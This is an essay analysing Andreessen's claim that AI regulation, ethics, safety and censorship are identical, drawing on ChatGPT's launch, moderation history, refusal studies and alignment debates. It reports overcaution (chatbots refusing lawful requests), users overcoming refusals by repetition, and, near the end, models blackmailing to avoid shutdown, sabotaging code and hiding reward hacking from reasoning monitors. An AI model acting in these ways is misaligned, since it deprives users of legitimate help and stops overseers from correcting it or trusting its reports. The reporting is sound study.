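# Marc Andreessen's claim that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship are the same thing

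## What Andreessen wrote in December 2022

On 3 December 2022 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter: “‘AI regulation’ = ‘AI ethics’ = ‘AI safety’ = ‘AI censorship’. They’re the same thing.” ChatGPT, which gave much of the public its first experience of AI that could write and converse, had been released three days earlier. Some users were already complaining about requests it refused, and others about the answers it gave. Andreessen made an unusually strong claim by equating the four terms, and he tied those complaints to an older dispute over who may remove speech from the internet.

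Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the browser that opened the web to ordinary users in 1993, and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He had long invested in AI companies and had sat on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook, since 2008. His biography on the firm's site, *Marc Andreessen*, still lists the board seat.

### The posts around the equation

Andreessen posted the equation as part of a series over three days. Chicago Boyz, a group blog, reproduced three of the posts, with their dates, later that month. On 2 December he wrote that the censorship pressure on social media over the previous decade “pales in comparison” to the pressure AI would face. He posted the equation on the 3rd. Two minutes later, according to The Intercept, an American investigative news site, he added that AI “is a tool for use by people”, followed by a second, shorter equation, “Censoring AI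 = censoring people.” On the 4th he predicted that the pressure on AI and the backlash against it would define the next century of civilisation. He called search and social media “the opening skirmishes” and ended with “This is the big one. World War Orwell.”

Andreessen published the main post on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) on 3 December 2022. Both The Intercept and the Global Nerdy blog post *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take* give that date. The blog post reproduces a screenshot that includes the sentence "They're the same thing", while The Intercept quoted only the equation.

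The posts of 2 and 4 December are forecasts. Even if they came true in full, and governments and activists pressed AI companies hard to suppress what chatbots say, AI regulation, ethics, safety and censorship could still be different things. The two-minute follow-up supports Andreessen's claim that they are the same more than either forecast does, because it adds the premise that a chatbot is an instrument, so whoever restricts it restricts the person using it. He returned to the theme in an essay that Fortune (2023) covered the following June and in an interview that UnHerd (2024) reported eighteen months after that, but he stated the claim most plainly in these December 2022 posts.

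### ChatGPT and Twitter

OpenAI released ChatGPT free of charge on Wednesday 30 November. It passed a million users in less than a week, according to *ChatGPT*, a BBC news report from early December. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second system that scores answers. OpenAI then trained the chatbot further to favour answers that scored well. It credited this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers.

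OpenAI had tried to make the model decline “inappropriate requests”, a response known as a refusal. It had also added an output filter, which could warn about or block certain kinds of text without changing the model. The company told users that the model would sometimes obey harmful instructions or “exhibit biased behavior”, and that the filter would let some bad text through and block some that was fine. OpenAI added that training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

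Users quickly found that ChatGPT refused some offensive requests but met others. Mike Pearl, a Mashable journalist, tried to provoke it into offensive remarks and concluded, as quoted by the BBC, that “its taboo avoidance system is pretty comprehensive”. Alba (2022) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* that it would not list merits of Nazi ideology, but that one user had got it to write a lyric saying that a woman in a lab coat is probably there to clean the floor.

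A well-known example of the complaint about refusals came a few weeks after Andreessen's post. On 23 December, Alex Epstein, author of *Fossil Future*, reported that ChatGPT would no longer make the case for fossil fuels. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was "unintended". A couple of days later, the writer at Chicago Boyz asked the chatbot Epstein's exact question and got a decent essay on the benefits of fossil fuels. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a settled policy. It is better evidence that nobody outside OpenAI could tell a policy from an accident, which is reason enough for some unease. The same writer argued that because a chatbot gives one answer while a search engine returns many links, whoever shapes the chatbot's answer has more influence over what people believe.

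Elon Musk had completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October. Andreessen Horowitz had agreed in May to put $400 million into the deal. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen's Role in Musk-Twitter Bid Sets Up Meta Conflict* (2022) pointed out that the investment was awkward given Andreessen's board seat at Meta, a rival. Musk began undoing Twitter's content moderation, the process of deciding which users' posts to remove, hide or label. He mocked the old practices, fired staff and restored accounts that earlier managers had banned.

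On 2 December, the day of Andreessen's "pales in comparison" post, the journalist Matt Taibbi published the first of the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk had given to selected writers. It covered Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the presidential candidate Joe Biden. Musk said that Twitter had acted on government orders, but Taibbi reported that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in that decision. Andreessen did not say in the post what prompted it, so any link to the documents is a guess. But anyone reading Twitter that weekend could see both a story about a company suppressing news and one about a chatbot declining to answer, and people were already widely using "censorship" to describe the first.

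### The first press response

The Intercept replied on 8 December, under the headline *The Internet's New Favorite AI Proposes Torturing Iranians and Surveilling Mosques*. The article starts from an experiment by Steven Piantadosi, who heads the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley. On 4 December, the day after Andreessen's equation, Piantadosi posted a series of requests he had made to ChatGPT for short Python programs. When he asked for a program to determine whether to torture a person, ChatGPT wrote code that returned yes if the person came from North Korea, Syria or Iran.

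The Intercept's reporter then tried similar requests, including one for code to pick out air travellers who pose a security risk. ChatGPT wrote a scoring formula and illustrated it with two invented passengers. "John Smith", an American who had visited Syria and Iraq, scored 3, while "Ali Mohammad" scored 4 for being a Syrian national. ChatGPT sometimes declined, with an explanation that such a program would be discriminatory, but wrote the program when the reporter repeated the request.

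These demonstrations were picked because they were alarming, and they don't show how often ChatGPT behaved this way. They do show that it could, and that users could easily overcome its refusals in that first week by persisting. A system that refuses a request at first but grants it on the third attempt works poorly both as censorship and as a safeguard.

Piantadosi had also got ChatGPT to write code according to which only White or Asian men would make good scientists. By the time Alba reported this, OpenAI had changed the chatbot's response to tell users that race and gender were not appropriate grounds for such a judgement. Within days, a complaint about bias, a standard concern of AI ethics, had led OpenAI to make the chatbot refuse. This example bears more directly on Andreessen's claim, because someone who suspected that "AI ethics" is a polite name for deciding what a machine may say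 would be right about this case. Piantadosi, however, wanted the company to examine the model's architecture, training data and goals. He objected to Altman's suggestion that users give such answers a "thumbs down", because it left the repair to the public.

The Intercept also asked Piantadosi about Andreessen’s claim. “I don’t think that ‘censorship’ applies to a computer program,” he wrote. He added that there are plenty of programs that people would rather not write, such as ransomware and programs that commit fraud, and that “it’s not censorship to think hard about ensuring our technology is ethical.”

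The first part of Piantadosi's reply doesn't address Andreessen's claim, because Andreessen had not said that the software was the victim. His follow-up named the user, and a person who asks for an essay and is refused has at least a grievance, whether or not the refusal is censorship. The Intercept's reporter wrote that, by Andreessen's logic, food inspectors who keep tainted meat out of a refrigerator are censors too. That comparison has a similar weakness, because text, unlike meat, is expression. The second part of Piantadosi's reply is much harder for Andreessen to answer, since studying what a system does to people doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

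### Four terms and an equals sign

Judging whether the four terms mean the same thing requires defining them. AI regulation means binding rules that a state or an international body sets for building, selling or using AI. AI ethics is study and practice concerned with how AI treats people, including questions of bias, privacy, fairness and accountability. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It includes alignment, the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. By the end of 2022, alignment researchers were taking care to distinguish this problem from controlling what a chatbot says. Censorship occurs when someone with power over expression suppresses it against the wishes of those communicating. People disagree about whether a company's rules for its own product count as censorship.

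Regulation is a body of rules, ethics and safety are fields of work, and censorship is something one party does to another. Since the four terms don't all name the same kind of thing, the charitable reading of Andreessen's claim is that whatever counts as an instance of one also counts as an instance of the others.

Other people writing at the time distinguished between things that Andreessen treated as the same. A month after his post, Bernard (2023), in *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk*, sorted the uses of “safety” into “three largely distinct approaches”. The first aims to prevent disaster from a future superintelligent machine. The second aims to stop AI from perpetuating the bias in its training data, and to make sure that people understand its output for what it is. The third aims to keep a product from generating objectionable or harmful material. Bernard,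 who had run a content moderation team, recognised this as trust and safety, the industry’s name for writing and enforcing moderation rules. He used Musk as an example of how much the approaches differ, since Musk had called AI “potentially more dangerous than nukes” and helped to found OpenAI, but treated trust and safety at Twitter with contempt.

The example is some evidence against Andreessen's claim, but it isn't enough alone. People can want a thing under one name and reject it under another, just as a reader can admire a novelist and dislike a neighbour without knowing they are the same woman. To refute the claim, one has to show that the things themselves differ.

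Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the overlap between AI safety and AI ethics research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They gathered papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched their lists of safety and ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. Of these, 44.6 per cent contained only safety keywords, 45.9 per cent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 per cent both. The method is crude, because it would miss the overlap between two papers that treat the same problem in different vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller note, for example, that “transparency” in ethics and “interpretability” in safety both deal with systems that nobody can see into. Among researchers with at least two papers in the set, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists. The two fields therefore clearly overlap, but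 it would be surprising for nine papers in ten to use only one vocabulary if they were a single field.

Two categories overlap if they share a single case, but they are the same only if every case of each is also a case of the other. Andreessen equated four terms, which makes six pairs and, counting both directions, twelve claims of the form “every case of this is a case of that”. One clear exception to any of the twelve makes the equation false as written. He also wrote “They’re the same thing”, which leaves little room to read his equals signs as loosely indicating resemblance, though people often use them that way on social media.

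That week's events included exceptions to Andreessen's claim. The refusals that users ran into came from OpenAI's own training and filtering. If they were censorship, they were censorship without regulation, because the company chose them and no state had a binding rule requiring them. The same Intercept article also mentions ATLAS, a program that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to single out citizens who might lose their citizenship, and which takes national origin into account. A researcher who measured how ATLAS treats people from different countries would be doing AI ethics without suppressing anyone's expression.

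Andreessen's defenders could stop claiming that the four are identical and say only that regulation, ethics and safety are each a kind of censorship, and that there are other kinds too. The ATLAS researcher is a counterexample to that claim as well, but not to the claim that work done in the name of regulation, ethics or safety usually ends in control over what people can say and read, however it begins. That claim needs historical evidence, and Andreessen had the history of social media in mind.

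## The argument from social-media moderation

Andreessen gave no argument when he equated the four in December 2022, but his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published six months later, contains material for one. Under the heading "Will AI Ruin Our Society?", he wrote that he had had "a front row seat" to the fights over trust and safety at social media companies, which governments and activists had pressed for years to suppress a wide range of content. He argued that people were now applying the same concerns about hate speech and misinformation to AI, under the name of "AI alignment".

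Andreessen concluded from those fights that nobody can defend absolute free speech, because every country outlaws some content and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. Any service that carries or generates speech, he wrote, will therefore have some restrictions. But he also argued that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Once a company has a system for removing even the worst material, he expected government agencies and pressure groups to demand that it remove more, in a cycle that can run "apparently forever". Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. His evidence came from social media, so his argument depended on how closely AI would follow the same pattern.

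In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted its list of bad ideas, which includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "existential risk" and "sustainability" among twelve names for one "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list adds to the terms he treats as the same thing, and it suggests that he groups them because people use them as reasons to slow technology down. Sustainability has little to do with speech, but people do invoke it for that purpose, as they do tech ethics. Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), pointed out that Meta, on whose board he sat, had a large trust and safety workforce.

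By December 2024, Andreessen was citing AI itself as an example, in an interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in the media company. According to UnHerd, he told Weiss that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning, because AI companies had watched social media companies build one over a decade and decided to "do it up front". He called political control of AI a thousand times, maybe a million times, more dangerous than political control of social media, because AI would become "the control layer for everything", including schools, health care and government.

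These statements contain an argument with three premises. The first is that moderation rules that begin with narrow harms spread to lawful opinion. The second is that AI companies have inherited the pressures and vocabulary that caused this spread on social media. The third is that AI is a tool of the person using it, so restricting the tool restricts that person's speech. If all three are true, work done in the name of AI ethics, safety or regulation will tend to lead to limits on what people can say, but it would not follow that ethics, safety, regulation and censorship are the same thing.

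### From narrow harms to lawful opinion

Facebook's moderation during the pandemic is a good example. It had been removing false claims about vaccines and cures, and in February 2021 it began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It dropped that ban in May, when a laboratory origin had plainly become a serious possibility. A rule meant to stop people from hurting themselves had come to cover an open factual question. Twitter's blocking of the Hunter Biden laptop story is another example.

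Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describe something similar in companies' written rules. In 2024 they found that the makers of leading chatbots restricted far more than the law required. They say their group first documented this trend on social media in *Scope Creep*, a 2023 assessment of eight platforms' hate speech policies.

Moderation did spread, but Andreessen's claim that this was inevitable is much harder to defend. Facebook's ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made lasted less than four months. Musk dismantled much of Twitter's moderation, and in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Andreessen did allow for "certain exceptions" in 2023, and someone who shares his worry could reply that these reversals took a new owner or a new political climate.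 That would be a fair point about how fragile free expression is on private platforms, but the reversals still show that companies can loosen restrictions they have adopted.

His two lessons are also hard to reconcile. If every platform must have some restrictions, and any system of restrictions slides into mass suppression, then every platform is already heading there, whatever rules it chooses. Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use (*abusus non tollit usum*). Otherwise, he added, "we could have no laws at all".

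The social media history is better used to ask which removals were censorship. In *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines moderation as the ordinary business of making sure that customers like using a product. He defines censorship as a third party forbidding a message that the sender wants to send and the receiver wants to receive. To separate the two, he proposes a setting called "see banned posts". A platform would still remove the same posts and ban the same accounts, but anyone who turned the setting on would see everything. People who hate abuse could avoid it by leaving the setting off, and two banned users could still talk to each other.

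Alexander admits that the switch can look trivial, and asks the reader to imagine it in China. Anyone there could read about Tiananmen Square or the Shanghai lockdowns by clicking a button, and the state would lose most of its control over what people know. By the same test, Facebook censored the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, because willing readers had no button to click. Andreessen's complaint about social media therefore holds where platforms block posts from people who want to read them.

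The same test also counts against Andreessen, because by that test a large part of trust and safety work isn't censorship. It keeps harassment and spam away from people who don't want them. The test doesn't settle what to do about the rest, which includes Andreessen's own exceptions. Alexander lists arguments for what he calls true censorship, including that bomb-making instructions and child pornography aren't really ideas and that nobody should share them even with a willing recipient. He has less sympathy for such arguments than most people do, but grants that they sometimes have value.

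### What AI companies inherited

Andreessen told Weiss that "large sets of people" at AI companies write down policies and "encode them into these systems", so that what users experience is overwhelmingly intentional. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative campaign site, reported him as saying that the companies had also brought in many of social media's censors to continue their work. Some continuity is plausible, since Bernard had recognised the work of keeping chatbots inoffensive as the kind he used to do.

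Jacobs doubted that the same people were behind both campaigns. He pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone and who "ain't exactly woke". Yudkowsky is only one person, but he is a founding figure of the movement that Andreessen calls a cult, and the idea that AI safety is speech policing carried over from social media does not explain his involvement.

Andreessen's example was Google's Gemini chatbot, which in February 2024 produced racially implausible people when asked for historical scenes, including a black George Washington. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not exempted requests where this made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than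 Google intended and had refused harmless requests. Google had an obvious interest in calling the result a mistake. Raghavan's account contradicts Andreessen's claim that the outcome was "100% intentional", but it supports his point that people at Google had deliberately built in the push towards diversity.

"Censorship" is an odd word for most of what went wrong, though, because censorship withholds content, and apart from the refusals, Google's system gave users pictures they hadn't asked for. The natural complaint is that the system treated people differently by race without telling anyone. An AI ethics researcher could have made that complaint, and it is a reason to scrutinize the system more.

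In 2024 The Future of Free Speech tested six chatbots with 268 prompts on lawful but controversial subjects, including transgender athletes in women's sport and the theory that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, the chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers repeated the tests in 2025, the chatbots refused about 25 per cent. The prompts were chosen to test contentious subjects, so neither figure measures how often chatbots refused ordinary requests. Still, Andreessen was right to notice that chatbots were refusing many lawful requests on disputed questions.

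Refusals by AI models have fallen, which counts against Andreessen's claim to Weiss that AI was on a "hyper-accelerated version" of social media's path towards censorship. By the next year, they had dropped by more than a third. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues then tested eight newer models with 64 prompts each and again found fewer refusals than in 2024. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, ranked first overall for free-speech culture. The models from Alibaba and DeepSeek ranked last, which the researchers attributed to the Chinese state's control of AI-generated content. All the models except DeepSeek's were more willing to write abstract arguments on a subject than social media posts about it, which may be the only result that suggests an influence from the disputes over social-media moderation.

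The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found a different pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, released in July 2026. The Board asked ten large language models (LLMs), the systems that underlie chatbots, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14 per cent of the requests about countries that permit free expression and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. Anthropic's Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS (2026).

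The Board sent its requests from Australia to models running mostly on servers in the United States, so Thai and Chinese law did not obviously apply. Yet Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused a request for a flyer. Other models cited general policies against criticising named leaders, but criticised Western leaders without mentioning those policies. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and it could not determine whether the difference in treatment came from training data, attempts to align the models, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these.

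This is probably the best available evidence for Andreessen's general fear, but it fits poorly with his account of who is to blame. He blamed the "niche morality" of America's coastal elites, but the people this gap shelters from criticism are kings, a crown prince and the head of the Chinese Communist Party. The Board's study is also a work of AI ethics, from a body that grew out of trust and safety, and the Board wants AI companies to refuse political criticism less often and to disclose government pressure.

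### Whose speech a chatbot produces

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen repeated his December 2022 point that AI is a tool, saying that machine intelligence is "built to be a tool" and is a software application like any other. The Thai flyer shows why this view is appealing. Someone has a political message and an audience in mind, and wants help with the wording. If the chatbot is a writing tool like a pen, then anyone who stops it from helping is interfering with the writer.

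Much of the argument depends on that comparison, as Alexander's definition makes clear. On social media, the platform stands between two people, a sender and a receiver. When a user asks a chatbot a question, the user is the receiver and the company's product is the sender, so a refusal looks like a sender declining to speak. The company becomes a third party blocking a message only if the user counts as the author of what the chatbot writes.

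But a pen doesn't influence what its user writes about the King of Thailand, whereas a chatbot's choice of words depends on what its company trained it to prefer. Andreessen himself told Stratechery that AI "has what we design into it", where "we" means its builders. In that respect the company is more like a speechwriter than a seller of pens, and a speechwriter who turns down a client hasn't silenced him. The comparison is weaker when a few companies write for everybody, so Andreessen's point about AI as a control layer matters more to his case than the point about tools.

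American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech, or whose speech it is. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. If judges extend that reasoning to chatbots, the First Amendment would protect a company's decision to have its chatbot refuse a request, and a law forcing the chatbot to answer would itself raise a free-speech problem. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the protection would still apply if a platform left moderation decisions to an AI system.

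*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of such conversations. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her view, and a district judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

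The company's argument was a legal version of Andreessen's claim that restricting AI restricts its users, and another judge may yet accept it. Even then, it would protect users only from the state, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies such as OpenAI.

### From a warning to an identity

Andreessen's remedy is competition. In the 2023 essay he proposed that large companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can, without government protection for either, and that open-source AI, which anyone may copy and alter, should face no regulatory barriers. Such a market could offer a strict chatbot for children and a permissive one for adults, and a user who disliked one company's refusals could go to another. This would work roughly like Alexander's "see banned posts" setting. Some companies would still refuse some requests, and Andreessen could hardly recommend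 this market and also call those refusals censorship.

The part of his argument that holds up is a serious warning. Platforms' rules did come to cover lawful opinion, though this was not inevitable. Chatbot makers adopted some of the caution that went with those rules, and a state that dictates what chatbots may write probably restricts the people who use them. These points all concern rules about what a system may write.

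A week after the essay appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". His main objection was that Andreessen had conflated the worry that AI will say offensive things with the worry that it will not do what its makers intend. The second worry would remain even if every chatbot were free to offend. Patel also called it obviously false that people completely control any system they build, and added that "a hacker like Marc should know that".

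Andreessen's essay contains much of the evidence for Patel's charge. He wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had used the term "AI safety", that "AI alignment" had since replaced it as the focus moved to social harms, and that this shift frustrated the original safety people. Their frustration implies that the two concerns are different. He called the fear of extinction "a profound category error" and its believers a cult, but he didn't call it censorship. His main objection to regulation was that established companies would use it to shut out competitors, which applies equally to AI that produces no text or speech. He also wanted governments to use AI in cyberdefence and biological defence, which is AI safety in the ordinary sense, and to ban any harmful use that existing law had missed, which is AI regulation.

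## Why alignment is not output filtering

Whether Patel's two worries can be separated in practice depends on how a chatbot works. Gemini, for example, declined to write a flyer criticising Thailand's king. A company can block such a flyer with an output filter or train the model to refuse to write it, and neither requires solving the problem that alignment researchers work on.

### How a chatbot comes to withhold an answer

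A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one and adds it to the text. Without further training or checks, a model that has learned from a lot of political writing can produce a political flyer just as it produces any other text.

An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks what the main model has written before the user sees it. It estimates how likely the draft is to fall into a forbidden category. If the estimate passes a threshold, the company's software withholds the draft and shows a stock message instead. The main model still writes the flyer, and the user would see it if the company switched the filter off.

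RLHF changes the model itself. The standard method assumes that if the reward model gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, a rater prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a flyer that insults a king, refusals earn higher scores, and further training adjusts the model until it is most likely to write a refusal, so there is no hidden flyer to release.

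Users can't easily tell an output filter from a trained refusal. But alignment concerns what the system tries to do, and an output filter doesn't change that.

RLHF is harder to separate from alignment, because engineers use it both to align a model and to restrict what it says. The reward model combines everything the raters cared about into one score, so an answer can lose points for being rude, for being false or for ignoring the question. The same procedure teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and to avoid jokes about women in lab coats. Someone watching people rank answers could not tell from the procedure alone whether they were making the model reliable or timid, so Andreessen's suspicion has some basis. Still, using one method for two purposes does not make the purposes the same, just as an editor who corrects a date is not censoring, even if the same editor also cuts a paragraph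 because the owner dislikes it.

### The case that alignment researchers made

Global Nerdy answered Andreessen by quoting The Intercept's remark that AI's boosters regard concerns about bias and real-world harm as bad for business. This is about motives, but people with money at stake are sometimes right. People writing about AI companies rather than Andreessen made a better case, one of them before he posted.

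On 23 September 2022, ten weeks before Andreessen made his claim, a writer called Yitz warned that companies were discrediting the field of AI safety by calling their content blocking "AI safety". Yitz had some background in media relations and had collected tweets that mentioned "AI safety" or "AI ethics" with contempt. A handful of tweets is weak evidence of public opinion, as readers objected, though Andreessen's claim resembles them. Yitz suspected that companies blocked content mainly to protect themselves from liability. Once a company has released a capable model and described it in detail, others can build a copy without the filter within months, so the filter protects the company more than the public.

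Yitz also argued that a model that can produce a harmful answer isn't aligned, even if a filter keeps the answer from the user, and that the filter may hide faults people would otherwise find and report. One reader replied that a model so easily restricted is hardly the kind to fear, since safety researchers worry about systems that get around their restrictions. Yitz's test is also too strict, because a model that writes gory fiction on request may be doing what its designer wants. But blocking an answer doesn't change whatever led the model to produce it.

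One piece of Yitz's advice helps Andreessen's case. If a company had to restrict content, Yitz preferred that it leave material out of the training data rather than openly block requests, because users would find this less oppressive. Another reader said this was advice on how to censor people without their noticing, and wanted restrictions to be blatant. That reader had the stronger argument, because people can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

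Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF, raised the same worry on 13 December 2022. Companies were using alignment techniques to train very cautious chatbots, and he feared that people annoyed by those chatbots would come to think of alignment as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. He defined alignment as a technical problem and said he cared about it mainly because without it AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at around 10–20 per cent.

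Christiano's figure is a personal judgement, and someone who puts the risk near zero can still accept his distinction. He wrote that if researchers solved alignment, each developer could decide whether its systems produced sexual content or commented on politics, and customers could choose among them. That is close to the market Andreessen recommends. As an alignment researcher, Christiano took no side on those choices. But he wanted to stop developers from deploying systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and would help states intervene if necessary. He was therefore prepared to support a kind of AI regulation unrelated to what a chatbot may say.

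A commenter objected that if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, they might give all of them the same ideology, which would make hostility towards alignment less unreasonable. Christiano answered that developers already have cruder ways to change a model's behaviour, and that people who fear this use of AI should oppose it, or oppose AI development, instead of hoping that nobody can control AI. He maintained that alignment is distinct from such uses "even if it facilitates them". This is a significant concession, because it means alignment can be a means of censorship. If a government wanted chatbots to protect its leaders from criticism, an aligned model would do this better than a filtered one.

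Scott Alexander, whose test for telling moderation from censorship came up earlier, wrote about ChatGPT in the same fortnight. He argued that, whether readers thought it vital or embarrassing to stop a chatbot from making racist remarks, OpenAI had tried hard to do so and failed. He compared this with an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a story-writing model to leave out violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate, and never got it to zero.

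Alexander didn't know what instructions OpenAI had given its raters, but guessed that they had three goals, which were to be helpful and clear, tell the truth, and avoid giving offence. These goals conflict. When ChatGPT didn't know an answer, it made one up, because a confident answer looks more helpful than admitting ignorance. It avoided saying that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. Penalising one kind of failure can push a model towards another, so training can cycle between failures.

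Andreessen could cite the height example in support of his claim, because training the model to avoid offence had kept a true answer from the user. Alexander saw it as a symptom of a worse problem, that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". He also expected the method to fail on cleverer systems. Raters can reward only the behaviour they see, so a capable AI that didn't share their aims could behave well while observed and pursue its own aims afterwards. In 2022 this was speculation about future models.

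Alexander wanted people who object to racist AI and people who fear catastrophe to join forces, because neither group would get what it wanted from systems that nobody could control. Stephen Casper took a similar view in what he called "a reply but not an objection" to Christiano. He accepted the warning about inoffensive chatbots but thought that work on present-day harms and existential risk had too much in common to be kept apart. Some problems in current systems also arise in more dangerous ones. For instance, making self-driving cars safe requires methods for detecting unfamiliar situations, and making recommender systems good for people requires working out what they want rather than what they click on.

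Casper thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that alignment suffered more from its researchers' neglect of near-term problems than from timid chatbots, though he offered only recent conversations as evidence. A commenter argued the opposite, saying that the engineers building AI see many critics of bias as scolds, so people worried about extinction should keep their distance from those critics. Casper also wrote that laws against discriminatory AI might help to create audits and bureaucracy that would later slow the release of risky systems. AI ethics, safety and regulation would then be working together to hold technology back, and Andreessen might well feel vindicated. But this wouldn't be censorship, because an audit that delays a self-driving car doesn't suppress anyone's expression.

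### A new name for the field

Yudkowsky responded to the confusion by campaigning for a new name, "AI notkilleveryoneism", which was blunt enough to be hard to mistake for content moderation. It did not catch on widely. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article by Albergotti (2024) for the news site Semafor, he explained that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that different problems need different thinking. He also guessed that people working on bias were broadening the term "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

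Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that "AI safety" had always covered a wide range of harms and that others were now trying to narrow it. David Krueger, a longstanding researcher on existential risk, gives a history in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that fits neither account very well. As he remembers it, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 and deliberately broadened it to include problems like self-driving car crashes, because that made their concern look more respectable. They later popularised "AI existential safety" to reverse this broadening. Krueger adds that racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models, which made it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole field as "wokeness".

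If he is right, safety researchers share the blame for the confusion that Andreessen exploited. But even a critic of content moderation like Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that there is "obviously" a difference between reducing existential risk and deciding how many women in headscarves an image generator should draw. Solana blamed the confusion on people preoccupied with diversity, who he said benefited from it.

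### Free speech without alignment, and the reverse

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that will write anything lawful and reliably does what its user intends. The chatbot has no output filter for opinions and no trained refusals on disputed subjects. This company needs alignment at least as much as a cautious rival does. If a dissident asks for a pamphlet quoting the king's speeches and the chatbot invents the quotations, the pamphlet is useless even though nothing was censored. The company would probably use RLHF to fix this. The model would then be aligned without the restrictions Andreessen complained about. It might still be unsafe in the hands of someone with bad intentions, because alignment is only part of AI safety.

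A model can act against its instructions without saying anything offensive. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. In an earlier round of experiments, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers build such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't measure how common it is. But an output filter for offensive language would do little to prevent this behaviour, since a model can sabotage a program while writing politely.

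A training run at Google comes closer to a direct test of what happens when a company penalises a model's words instead of its behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They also sometimes reward hack, which means they earn a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In this small run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reports that words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

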